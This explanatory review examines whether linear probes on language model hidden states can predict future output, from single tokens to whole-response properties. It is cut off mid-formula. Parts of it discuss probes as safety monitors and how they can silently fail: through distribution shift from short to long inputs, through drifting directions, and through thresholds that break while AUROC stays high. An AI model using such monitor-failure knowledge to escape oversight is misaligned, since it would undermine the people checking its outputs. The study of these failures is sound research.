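# Do linear probes of language models keep predicting the output as generation becomes more open-ended?

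## What is a linear probe, and what would count as its failure?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the term in work on image classifiers. It compared probes to thermometers because a researcher can place many of them in a network without affecting what the network does. Researchers have since fitted probes to language models to predict anything from whether a sentence is grammatical to the length of a response the model has not yet begun.

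Linear probes often predict the output well when it is short and the prompt nearly determines it, as with a letter in a multiple-choice test. It is much less clear whether they still do when a model writes a story or carries on a long conversation. This is partly because people use "predicting the output" to describe quite different measurements, and because a probe's score can fall, or stay misleadingly high, for unrelated reasons.

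The question matters to anyone who monitors a model by its internals. A probe adds little computation because it uses numbers the model already computes, whereas checking every exchange with a second language model can double the cost. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed the probes that Google has deployed on its Gemini models. Those probes (the best of which are not linear) classify the user's prompt. A probe that could predict whether the response will be harmful would let a developer stop it before anyone saw it. But if the developer tested such a probe on short answers and then relied on it for long ones, it might stop predicting the output without any visible sign.

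### How a language model produces text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a list of numbers, typically a few thousand of them, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the list at every position, using only that list and the lists at earlier positions. The list at one token position and one layer is called a hidden state. A 50-token prompt in a 32-layer model therefore yields 1,600 hidden states, and a researcher fitting a probe has to choose among them.

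After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. Under greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt always gives the same response. Under sampling, it picks at random according to the probabilities, so the response can vary.

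Each run of the model uses only the text so far and its fixed weights. Any information about the tenth sentence that exists before the model writes the first must therefore be in the hidden states, derived from the prompt. The hidden states don't contain the random choices that sampling will make later, which limits what any probe could predict.

### Fitting and scoring a probe

To fit a probe, a researcher gathers many texts, records the hidden state at a chosen position and layer for each, and labels each text with the property of interest, which is the probe's target. Suppose the target is whether the model's response will exceed 100 words, and suppose, unrealistically, that a hidden state has three numbers. Four invented prompts might look like this:

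| Prompt | Hidden state at the last token | Over 100 words? | Score | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Peru? | (0.2, 1.0, 0.5) | no | −1.6 | 0.17 |
| Spell "rhythm". | (0.4, 1.6, −0.3) | no | −1.8 | 0.14 |
| Explain how tides work. | (1.5, 0.6, 0.4) | yes | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| Write a story about a lighthouse. | (2.1, 0.9, −0.2) | yes | 2.3 | 0.91 |

The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. With weights (2, −1, 0) and constant −1, the lighthouse prompt gets a score of 2 × 2.1 − 1 × 0.9 + 0 × (−0.2) − 1 = 2.3. A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability. Fitting the probe means searching for the weights and constant that bring these probabilities as close as possible to the labels, usually with a penalty that keeps the weights small. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in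 Language Models* (2026) trains such a probe to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, with the hidden state at each sentence's last token as input.

Suppose a prompt that was not used to fit the probe has hidden state (1.2, 0.9, 0.1). Its score is 2.4 − 0.9 − 1 = 0.5, so the probe gives a 62 per cent chance of a long response. Only predictions on unseen examples like this one count as evidence that the probe works, because a real probe has thousands of weights and can fit a small training set by chance.

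A common measure of probe performance is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. For example, if two unseen prompts that lead to long responses score 0.5 and 1.9, and two that lead to short ones score −1.2 and 0.8, the long response has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the probe has the order backwards, so its scores still carry information. Because AUROC depends only on order, it can stay high while every score drifts upward and a fixed alarm threshold stops working.

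### Why researchers keep the probe simple

A probe does not have to be linear. A small neural network can take the same hidden state and will often predict better, but a powerful probe may compute the answer itself. If the hidden states encode only the words of an arithmetic problem, a strong enough network could do the sum, and we could not tell from its success whether the language model had also done it.

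No layer of a network can add information about the input, but a layer can make that information easier to extract. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion. A printout of the image file's raw bytes contains everything the picture contains, but a person would recognise the danger in time only from the picture. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of their linear probes fell from 94 per cent after the first block of layers to 31 per cent after the last. Because a linear probe can do very little computation itself, this drop is evidence of work the network had already done.

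Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how far a probe's accuracy could come from memorisation. They gave words random labels, which a probe could predict only by memorising them, and subtracted its accuracy on these labels from its accuracy on the real task. The difference was largest for linear probes and their close relatives. On the harder task of recovering the grammatical links between words, though, small neural networks were the most accurate, so restricting probes to linear ones can lower accuracy. A failed linear probe shows only that the property is not linearly readable at that point in the network, as *Excess Separability* (2026) also cautions, following earlier work.

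There are good arguments against using only linear probes. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reports the argument that estimating how much information a hidden state holds requires the most powerful probe available. For monitoring, too, it hardly matters whether the model or the probe computes the answer as long as it is right, so Kramár and colleagues had no reason to use only linear probes. Linear probes make the most sense for testing whether the model has already computed something about what it will write, in a form that a weighted sum of the hidden state's values can pick up.

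### Reading and intervening

The weights of a linear probe also define a direction in the space of hidden states along which the probe's score increases. In the toy example, this direction is (2, −1, 0). Steering means adding such a direction to the model's hidden states during generation to see whether the output changes. Adding it once to the hidden state of the Peru prompt gives (2.2, 0, 0.5) and raises the score from −1.6 to 3.4. The score is bound to rise, because it is computed from the numbers the researcher changed. Steering tests whether the model then writes a longer answer about Peru.

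Steering often fails even when a probe predicts well. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) fitted probes to predict what kind of event comes next in a story, then steered two models towards and away from "social" events, which change relations between characters. At the higher steering strengths, the share of social events moved in both directions as intended in OLMo-3.1-32B. It did not in Gemma-4-31B, although Gemma's probes had predicted upcoming events better than those of any other model in the study.

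Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one from another run to test whether the output changes accordingly. In a simple example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrites one hidden state with the corresponding one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now produces "Paris", replacing that hidden state was enough to change the answer. If it still produces "Rome", the relevant information was elsewhere. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that the technique has several other names, including causal tracing.

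A third kind of intervention removes parts of the model's hidden states. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) split the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B into thousands of separate components, then ranked them by how heavily a truth probe weighted them and by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. The two rankings shared only about 12 per cent of their top entries. Deleting components that ranked high on both flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of the model's answers. Deleting the same number of components that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6 per cent, and deleting random ones flipped 1 per cent. This is one probe in one small model, with one-word answers, but it shows that a probe can predict well while giving heavy weight to many components that have relatively little effect on the model's answer.

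*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, distinguishes three standards of evidence for a probe. The first is whether the probe works on new examples of the kind it was fitted on. The second is whether it keeps working, without refitting, when the experimenter changes the input, say from picking up a red mug to picking up a blue bowl. The third is whether pushing the model's hidden states along the probe's direction changes the model's behaviour.

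### Three kinds of target

Many results that people quote as "predicting the output" do not concern future output. Some of the probes predict a property of the input instead. The Gemini probes classify prompts as cyber-offensive or harmless, and other probes predict whether a supplied sentence is grammatical. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs do badly on long ones. This is a serious problem for monitoring, but it is not direct evidence about whether hidden states predict a long response.

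Other probes predict a property of text that has already been written. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models a question together with a "Yes" or "No" answer and fitted a probe to predict whether the answer was factual. They used the hidden state at the answer token so that they could examine answers the model would never have given on its own. Safety monitors that average over the tokens of a finished response are also probes of this kind.

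The remaining probe targets are properties of text the model has not yet written. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recorded hidden states at the end of the prompt and tried to predict features of the whole response from them, such as its length or which animal would appear in a story (*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*). They chose features that could not be inferred from the first token of the response. Their probes were small neural networks and their models used greedy decoding, so even this study does not quite test linear probes under ordinary sampling.

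The categories are easy to confuse when answers are short. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two multiple-choice targets: the correct option, which the question determines, and the option the model will choose. If a model gets 90 per cent of questions right, a probe that tracks the correct option perfectly, but has no other information about the model's choice, will still match that choice 90 per cent of the time. A probe can therefore score highly on constrained tasks by tracking the correct option, and there is no reason to expect that score to carry over to tasks where the question does less to determine the answer.

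### What makes generation open-ended

Generation is open-ended when the prompt determines little of the output. The length of the response, the number of acceptable responses, and the number of turns in the exchange all contribute, and they can vary independently. A motto for a social media page is one line long but has countless acceptable versions. The first thousand digits of pi are a long response with only one acceptable version. A vocabulary drill can run for a hundred turns with one correct word in each. An experiment that moves from multiple-choice questions to stories changes both length and the number of acceptable responses, so if the probe gets worse, it is unclear which change was responsible.

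The number of acceptable responses is the hardest of these to measure. *Generation Space Size* (Yu, Jabbar and colleagues, 2025) avoids counting them by pairing prompts where one clearly allows more responses than the other, such as "Name a land animal" and "What is the fastest land animal?". It tests automatic measures of openness on 9,300 such pairs. The best measure for each of five models put between 60 and 75 per cent of the pairs in the right order, where guessing would give 50. For now it seems safer to control openness through the design of the prompts than to estimate it afterwards.

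Yu and colleagues also distinguish the responses that would be acceptable from those a model would actually give, and the second set is what matters for a probe. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sampled 50 responses per model to each of 100 open-ended queries. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to one query exceeded 0.8, on a scale where randomly paired responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that random pairs are too easy a comparison, since any two answers to the same prompt have a lot in common, but they find that some of the effect survives a stricter one. To the extent that models repeat themselves, a prompt that looks open-ended to a person can produce a nearly fixed response, which is easier for a probe to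 predict than the prompt suggests.

### How the relation could fail

A probe that predicts short outputs could stop being informative about open-ended ones in at least five ways.

- The outcome may not be settled yet: in puzzles that Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave to a small model, their reader (a close relative of a linear probe) identified the final answer no better than chance sixteen tokens before the model wrote it in its conclusion, and 86 per cent of the time one token before.
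- The information may be present in a form that needs a nonlinear reader.
- The direction may have moved, as when Lampinen and colleagues saw factual and non-factual answers swap sides along a fixed "factuality" direction in the course of a conversation.
- The probe may only repeat what the text shows, in which case a text-only baseline, a predictor that sees the same text and none of the hidden states, would do as well.
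- The information may be decodable although the model does not use it, like most of the components that the truth probe of Tiwari and colleagues relied on.

A linear probe can score low because the outcome is not yet settled, because the model encodes it nonlinearly, or because the direction that encodes it has moved. The score alone does not show which. The chance-level result of Han and colleagues is consistent with a model that has not yet reached its answer, but also with one that stores the answer in a form their probe could not read. If sampling has yet to decide the outcome, no monitor could do better, and it would be odd to call that a failure of the probe. If the encoding is nonlinear, a different kind of probe is needed. If the direction has moved, a refit probe (one fitted again under the new conditions) may recover everything that a frozen probe (one applied unchanged) has lost.

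A probe can score very well even if it only recovers what the text already says, or if it picks up information the model does not use. Recovering what the text says is fine for a monitor that only has to be accurate and use little compute, but it undercuts any claim that hidden states reveal something a reader could not get from the text. Information the model does not use can predict the output as long as it correlates with whatever drives the answer, and fitting a probe on short, constrained tasks does little to test whether that correlation breaks.

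## How many tokens ahead can a linear probe read?

The simplest piece of future output to predict is a single token at a fixed distance. At a distance of one, a linear probe is almost certain to work, because every language model already uses one to predict the next token. The model multiplies its final hidden state by a matrix with one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, from which the model computes the token's probability. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2026), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, write the probability that token y follows text h as proportional to exp(φ(h) · ψ(y)), where φ(h) is the final hidden state, which depends only on the text, and ψ(y) is the token's row of weights, which depends only on the token.

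Nothing guarantees a linear readout two tokens ahead. Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, use the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in", which a model continues with "New" and then "York". Before the model has written "New", the chance that the second token will be "York" is a sum over everything the first token could be:

P("New") × P("York" after "New") + P("the") × P("York" after "the") + …

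The current run of the model gives the first factor in each product. The second normally requires another run, on the text with a candidate next token added. The model studied, GPT-J-6B, has a vocabulary of 50,400 tokens, so computing the sum exactly would take 50,400 more runs, and that number multiplies with each extra token of distance. If a probe can still read "York" from the hidden state at "in", either the model has already computed something about that token or the current text contains something that correlates with it.

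### Why later tokens might leave a trace

Training scores a model only on its prediction of the next token at each position in a text. But later positions use earlier hidden states through attention, so training can adjust what the model computes at position 5 to reduce an error at position 20.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tested two explanations for why probes find information about later tokens. One is "pre-caching", in which the model computes information that is useless at the current position for use at a later one. The other is "breadcrumbs", in which the features that help predict the next token also happen to help with later ones. To separate them, they trained "myopic" models, in which an error at one position cannot adjust the computation at earlier positions. A myopic model can still use its earlier hidden states, but it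 is not trained to make those states useful for later tokens.

The first experiment used an artificial task in which it helps to compute values before they are needed. The model receives a random number x at each position. Some of the time it must output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers, and otherwise it repeats the current number. The efficient solution is to compute sin(10x) as each number arrives, even though it isn't needed at that position, and linear probes could read this value from the ordinary models after the first layer. The probes could not have computed it from x, because sin(10x) has almost no linear relation to x. When the sum was required 30 per cent of the time, the ordinary model's error was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

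On English text, by contrast, myopic training worked almost as well as ordinary training. A model of GPT-2's size (124 million parameters) reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, where lower is better. A version that could not use earlier hidden states reached only 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of context, although its training gave it no incentive to prepare for later tokens. This favours the breadcrumbs explanation. The gap in loss between ordinary and myopic training grew in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, so preparation may matter more in the models people use now. However, all of this training used sequences of 64 tokens, which leaves little room to prepare far ahead.

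*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) adds a third route, called circuit sharing. A model applies the same weights at every position, so a computation that helps at one position will also run at others where it does not. In a toy task, a small model saw a run of random tokens and then had to output the most frequent one. Linear probes could read the most frequent token so far even during the random run, when it did not help predict the next token, but they did substantially worse if training had blocked pre-caching or circuit sharing. In a model of the board game Othello, training pushed much more strongly towards representing the squares that affected the next legal move than the rest of the board.

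How far ahead a probe can read depends a good deal on which route dominates. Breadcrumbs are by-products of predicting the next token, so they should become less informative about tokens further ahead. Information the model has prepared for a particular later token could stay readable until the model gets there.

### What a perfect predictor would have to track

There is also an argument from theory that predicting the next token well, again and again, requires information about the whole future. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate it with a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Suppose an observer who does not know where in the cycle the process is sees two symbols:

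| Symbols seen | Next symbol | Symbol after next |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0 or 1, equally likely | always 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 1 in 75 per cent of cases |

After "0, 1", the next symbol is the random bit, and the one after it is always 0. After "1, 0", the process could be at either of two points in its cycle. The next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after either sequence, so a predictor that only had to predict that symbol could treat the sequences alike, but it would need to distinguish them to predict the symbol after that. The best possible predictor therefore keeps a "belief state", a probability for each point the process might have reached, which implies a forecast of every later symbol. Predictability need not fall with distance, since in the first row of the table the next symbol is random but the one after it is certain.

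Shai and colleagues trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on processes of this kind and used linear regression to look for the belief states. In one process with three hidden states, they could read the belief states from the last layer. In another, which emits two random bits and then a bit that depends on whether those two match, a linear probe on any single layer missed some of the information, but one on all the layers joined together recovered the belief states. Distances between the recovered states closely matched the theoretical distances (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but matched differences in next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31).

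The processes were much simpler than the language a chatbot handles, with only three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. The belief states of natural language would not fit into a model's hidden state without compression, and nobody knows what a model would discard. The argument is also weaker for transformers than for networks that must compress the past into one running summary, because a transformer can look back at earlier positions. Theory also doesn't require the encoding to be linear. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the two-random-bits task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly.

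Golowich and colleagues approached the same question from the outputs of real language models. These outputs can be arranged in a table with a row for every possible text so far, a column for every possible continuation, and the continuation's log-probability in each cell. If the table has low rank, meaning every row is a weighted sum of a few basic rows, then a short list of numbers summarises each text, and the log-probability of any whole continuation is a linear function of that list. The model's built-in linear readout of the next token would then extend to entire responses.

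The full table is too large to compute, so the researchers sampled pieces of it, with up to 10,000 texts and as many continuations, and filled the cells with next-token logits after each continuation. The importance of successive components fell off as a power law, with an exponent of about 0.54 in the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-7B. When the exponent is above 0.5, a fixed number of components gives a fixed accuracy however large the table grows, whereas the number needed grows with the table when the exponent is below 0.5. A smaller OLMo model had an exponent of about 0.37 before any training, so models learn this structure. The researchers could also write a prompt as a weighted sum of unrelated nonsense prompts, query the model only on the nonsense, and combine the outputs into a coherent continuation of the original prompt.

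This result doesn't show that a linear probe will work. The method treats the model as a black box, so the short list of numbers need not be linearly readable from the hidden state at any one position and layer. Also, the probability that the eighth token will be "night" is a sum over all the continuations with "night" in eighth place, so a linear score for one complete continuation is not a linear score for that prediction.

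### Ordinary text

*Future Lens*, by Pal and colleagues, tested how well one hidden state of GPT-J-6B predicts later tokens. The paper's often-cited accuracy of 48 per cent did not come from a linear probe. Pal and colleagues transplanted the hidden state into a second run of GPT-J, behind a ten-token prompt they had optimised to bring out the later tokens, and used the rest of the network to produce the predictions. They also tried linear maps, which correctly predicted the token after next about a quarter of the time at the layer where the optimised prompt worked best. A baseline built from counts of which token follows which was correct 20 per cent of the time.

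Both numbers probably overstate how well the method works, because the tests used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which selects for predictable text. The optimised prompt's accuracy also depended heavily on GPT-J's confidence in its next token. It was 26 per cent where confidence was below 30 per cent, and 95 per cent where confidence was above 90 per cent.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) repeated the exercise with true linear probes on much larger and newer models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They had the models continue 1,200 passages from the Pile, a large collection of varied text, using greedy decoding. For each layer and distance, they fitted a probe to predict the token the model would write, and counted a prediction as correct if that token was among the probe's top five. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight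 tokens ahead it was no better than guessing the most common tokens at any layer of the three models.

The eight-token limit may partly reflect how little data the probe was trained on. A probe that chooses among all the tokens in Gemma-3-27B's vocabulary has about 1.4 billion weights (5,376 numbers in the hidden state times 262,208 tokens). Ma and Rui fitted theirs on 1,000 passages, probably around 100,000 positions. With so few examples per weight, a probe could easily miss a faint signal, and a larger training set might well extend the limit. Still, the drop towards the baseline is steep, as we would expect if most of the information consists of breadcrumbs.

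### Rhyming couplets

Ma and Rui used ordinary text as a control for their main experiment, which was on rhyming couplets. In a couplet, the first line determines the sound the second must end on, well before the model writes that word. For example, "She felt a sudden sense of fright," might be followed by "and hoped that dawn would end the night." They had another language model write 1,200 couplets, removed the second lines, and had each model under study write its own. Then they fitted linear probes to predict the second line's rhyme word from the hidden state at the line break.

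The rhyme word came eight tokens after the line break on average. Probes on ordinary text were useless at that distance, but probes at the line break predicted the rhyme word far better. They also did much better than probes at positions inside the second line, even though those positions are closer to the rhyme. On ordinary text, probes always did better closer to the target.

This concentration of information at the line break was stronger in larger models. Ma and Rui measured it as the gap in accuracy between a probe at the line break and a probe one token later. In Gemma-3, the gap rose from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the gap was indistinguishable from zero in models of up to 8 billion parameters but clearly positive in the largest model of each family. The gap could widen because the rhyme became easier to read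 at the line break or because it became harder to read one token later.

A good score at the line break could mean only that attention has copied "fright" forward from the end of the first line. Ma and Rui used activation patching to test whether the models used what the probes were reading. They ran a prompt ending in "fright" and replaced one of its hidden states with the corresponding one from a prompt ending in "fear". They did this for five pairs of prompts, with 20 sampled continuations each. One patched run continued "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear" even though that word was not in its prompt.

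In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word of the first line worked well in the early layers and stopped working around layer 30 of 62. Patching the line break began to work at about the same depth. At its best layer, 63 per cent of the new lines rhymed with the transplanted word (95 per cent interval: 48 to 78). The interval is wide because there were only five pairs, which ranged from 40 to 90 per cent. No other model showed a clear effect at the line break. The contrast is plainest when the patch replaces the hidden states at every layer at once:

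| Model | Lines rhyming with the transplanted word after a patch at the last word | After a patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Ma and Rui then traced how rhyme information gets from the last word to the line break in Gemma-3-27B. Attention consists of many separate units called heads, and five heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of this information. Patching only what those five heads passed along changed the rhyme 57 per cent of the time, nearly as often as replacing the whole hidden state.

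So in most of these models, information at the line break predicts the rhyme but has almost no effect on it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) report in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that larger models start the second line of a couplet with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that mark an approaching line ending become active and direct attention back to the first line, where the model retrieves the rhyme. A probe at the line break can predict the rhyme in such a model because the hidden state there and the rhyme both depend on the word "fright".

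Gemma-3-27B is probably not unique. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 2 9B towards a chosen rhyme by intervening at the line break. Ma and Rui did not test this model, which is older and smaller. The same kind of steering failed in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also found a feature in Gemma 2 for words that rhyme with "night". It tended to be active at the line break after the first line, but was inactive at the line break after the second, where no rhyme was due.

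*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports that interventions at the line break had no effect on the rhyme in smaller open models, across 444 prompt pairs and 8,640 composed lines. The interventions strongly affected the next token, but that effect faded before the end of the line. Model size may explain why these results differ from the first report of a plan at the line break, which studied a model two to three orders of magnitude larger.

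### Constraint and distance

The couplet study suggests that constraint matters more than distance. Almost anything could come eight tokens later in ordinary prose, whereas a rhyme scheme narrows the choice to a small family of words. I think this explanation is broadly right, but the two experiments also define the target differently. On ordinary text, the target is whichever token comes eighth. If the model adds an adjective, every later token shifts and the target changes, even though the content of the sentence has not. In the couplets, the target is the rhyme word, wherever it falls. The couplet probes may therefore do better partly because they predict a word by its role instead of its position. Fitting the same probes to the last word of unrhymed two-line poems would help separate this effect from the effect of constraint.

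Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) offer a cleaner comparison in *Internal Planning in Language Models* because they trained small models of the same design on different tasks. They compressed hidden states into discrete codes, rather than using linear probes, and estimated how much information the prompt's codes carry about the model's final-layer state at each later token. On sentences from an artificial grammar, where local rules largely determine each token, this information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. When the task was to find a path through a random network from a fixed start to a fixed goal, the information did not show the same steady decay, and on short paths the prompt revealed more about the second intermediate stop than about the first. The researchers suggest that the model works backwards from the goal.

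Each network had two valid paths and a decoy. On short paths, the hidden states for the prompt carried 7.6 times as much information about the valid path the model did not take as about the decoy. On longer paths, the ratio was only 1.45. A hidden state can evidently carry information about several continuations at once, which makes it harder for a probe to predict which one the model will write.

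Even when the prompt fully determines the answer, a probe can't predict it reliably if the model hasn't yet worked it out. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, gave models puzzles to solve through written reasoning and tried to predict the final answer from hidden states along the way. One puzzle asks whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. Prediction accuracy stayed near 50 per cent, the level of guessing, until the model had counted the last digit, and then exceeded 90 per cent. The probe was a small nonlinear network, so the early failure is unlikely to be due to the limits of linear probes. A rhyme is easier to predict because the model can pick up the sound of "fright" in a single forward pass.

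### Models trained to predict several tokens

Developers can train models to prepare for later tokens, even if ordinary training does little to encourage it. In multi-token prediction, the model learns to predict the next token and one or more after it from each position. DeepSeek trained its large V3 model this way, with one extra token.

In *LightMTP*, Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026) compared several such methods in models of about 1.5 billion parameters. They fitted linear probes to the last layer for every distance from 1 to 20 tokens, using up to two million positions for each. Multi-token training generally made later tokens easier to read and the next token harder. One variant gives each of the next four tokens its own linear output, which amounts to training the model and a set of linear probes together. Its hidden states were the most readable at distances of two to five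 tokens, but from twelve tokens on they were less readable than those of the model with ordinary training. This difference hints that the probes were still reading something at twelve tokens, beyond the distance at which Ma and Rui's probes stopped working.

LightMTP trains a model to predict its own later hidden states instead of later tokens. It improved the readability of later tokens more moderately, but one version did exactly as well as ordinary training on held-out text. Adding a penalty that keeps hidden states at different positions distinct made later tokens even more readable but made the model worse at modelling language, so more readable hidden states are not a sign of a better model.

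Some evidence suggests that multi-token training changes what models do as well as what probes can read. In Countdown, a game in which players combine four numbers to reach a target, the model with ordinary training solved 46 per cent of problems with unfamiliar targets, and the best LightMTP model solved 57 per cent. Models trained with most of these methods were also more likely to choose a first step from which the target could still be reached. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent benefit in their smaller models. Multi-token training raised accuracy on long paths from 60 to 85 per cent, but accuracy on short paths was slightly lower, at 88 per cent compared with 92 per cent.

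An important weakness of the probing comparison is that Czinczoll and colleagues probed only the last layer, which multi-token training affects most directly. In an ordinary model, information about later tokens may be easier to find in earlier layers. Pal and colleagues got their best results from the middle layers of GPT-J, and Shai and colleagues argue that multi-token training should require the same information as ordinary training but spread it differently across the layers. Some of the information that multi-token training seems to add at the last layer could therefore already be present in other layers of an ordinary model. Measuring how much would require probing every layer of both kinds of model.

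## What can be read about a whole response before it begins?

Ma and Rui found that linear probes could not predict the eighth token of an ordinary passage, but a probe might predict whether the passage will be long, wrong, or a refusal. Many different wordings share each of these properties, so a model's hidden states could determine such a property before the first token without determining the exact wording.

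Most experiments on this question fit a probe to hidden states from the end of the prompt and take the labels from the responses the model then writes. The labels therefore depend on the model. If the probe is meant to predict whether the answer will be right, a question about an obscure footballer's birthplace could be labeled "right" for one model and "wrong" for another.

A probe can predict well by detecting the type of request, so a successful prediction doesn't show that the model has planned its response. For example, almost any model will write more when asked how tides work than when asked for the capital of Peru.

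### Six targets

Dong and colleagues applied this design to six properties of a response:

| Target | Task for the model | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Answer a general request | Number of tokens, up to 1,000 |
| Reasoning steps | Solve a maths problem in numbered steps | Number of steps, up to 8 |
| Animal | Continue a story with one sentence that introduces an animal | One of four animals |
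| Final choice | Explain briefly, then choose an option | The option chosen, out of five |
| Correctness | Analyse a medical or science question, then choose an option | Right or wrong |
| Agreement with facts | Discuss a statement briefly, then support it or express doubt | Whether the model's stance fits the truth |

They used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families. Each came in a chat version and a base version, which was not trained to follow instructions. The researchers balanced the categories, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time for the animal, 20 per cent for the final choice and 50 per cent for the last two targets.

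The probes beat guessing on all six targets. Their predictions of length and reasoning steps correlated strongly with what the chat models went on to write, and more weakly with what the base models wrote. Length and steps were easiest to read in the middle layers, and the animal and the final choice in later ones. The other two targets were about equally readable in all but the first few layers.

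Dong and colleagues also trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another, for example training on grade-school maths problems and testing on competition problems. Predictions of length and number of steps became less accurate but still correlated well with the actual values, and predictions of the other four targets were still better than guessing. This makes it less likely that the probes had learned only patterns specific to one dataset.

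Within each of four families, with models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger models were easier to predict. This didn't hold across families, where a large model from one could be harder to predict than a small model from another. The comparison covered only length and the animal, because the larger models got too few questions wrong for a balanced set.

The researchers also asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the actual lengths, and most chat models did only slightly better and remained far below the probes. The comparison is a little unfair because the researchers checked each estimate against a response to the original prompt, which did not include the request for an estimate.

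### How far these results reach

The probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer, so their results don't show that a linear probe would work. Each unit in that layer takes its own weighted sum of the hidden state and replaces negative results with zero, and the probe then combines the units. Accuracy levelled off at around 8 units for correctness and agreement with facts, 16 for length and steps, and 32 for the animal and the final choice. These small sizes suggest that extracting the information takes little computation. But a linear probe for a yes-or-no target uses a single weighted sum, and accuracy was evidently still rising beyond one unit. The unit counts also don't rank the targets by nonlinearity, because even a linear classifier needs several weighted sums to choose among five options.

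The story task was less open-ended than it looks, because the model wrote only one sentence and the researchers kept only responses that featured one of that model's four most common animals. They also discarded responses that mentioned several animals or named one in the first two words. A probe that can predict the animal under these conditions may be no use for predicting a plot. The length task is better evidence about free text, since it used general requests and allowed much longer answers.

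Greedy decoding also made the task easier because it gave each prompt only one correct label. Under sampling, the same prompt might lead to an owl on one run and a rabbit on the next. Dong and colleagues suggest labelling each prompt with an average over several samples, or training the probe to predict a distribution, but they did not try either.

To get more probe data, the researchers also cut responses off several tokens before the revealing word and recorded the hidden state there. A half-written solution has fewer steps left to count, so if the test data included such examples, some predictions were easier than predicting from the prompt alone.

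The unfinished responses may also explain how the probes' accuracy changed over the course of a response. When the researchers applied their probes for the animal and for correctness at evenly spaced points through each response, accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that the model's hidden states reflect an overall plan at first, then mostly local wording, and finally the outcome, once there is enough text to make it clear. But if most of the cuts fell close to the revealing word, the probes were trained on many hidden states from the beginning and end of responses and few from the middle. They would then do worst in the middle even if the information was there throughout. Refitting a probe at each point would show which explanation is right.

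### Whether the answer will be right

For correctness, there is good evidence that a linear probe is enough. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, averaged the hidden states of questions that a model went on to answer correctly, did the same for questions it got wrong, and used the difference between the two averages as their direction:

w = μ(right) − μ(wrong)

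score(h) = (h − m) · w / |w|

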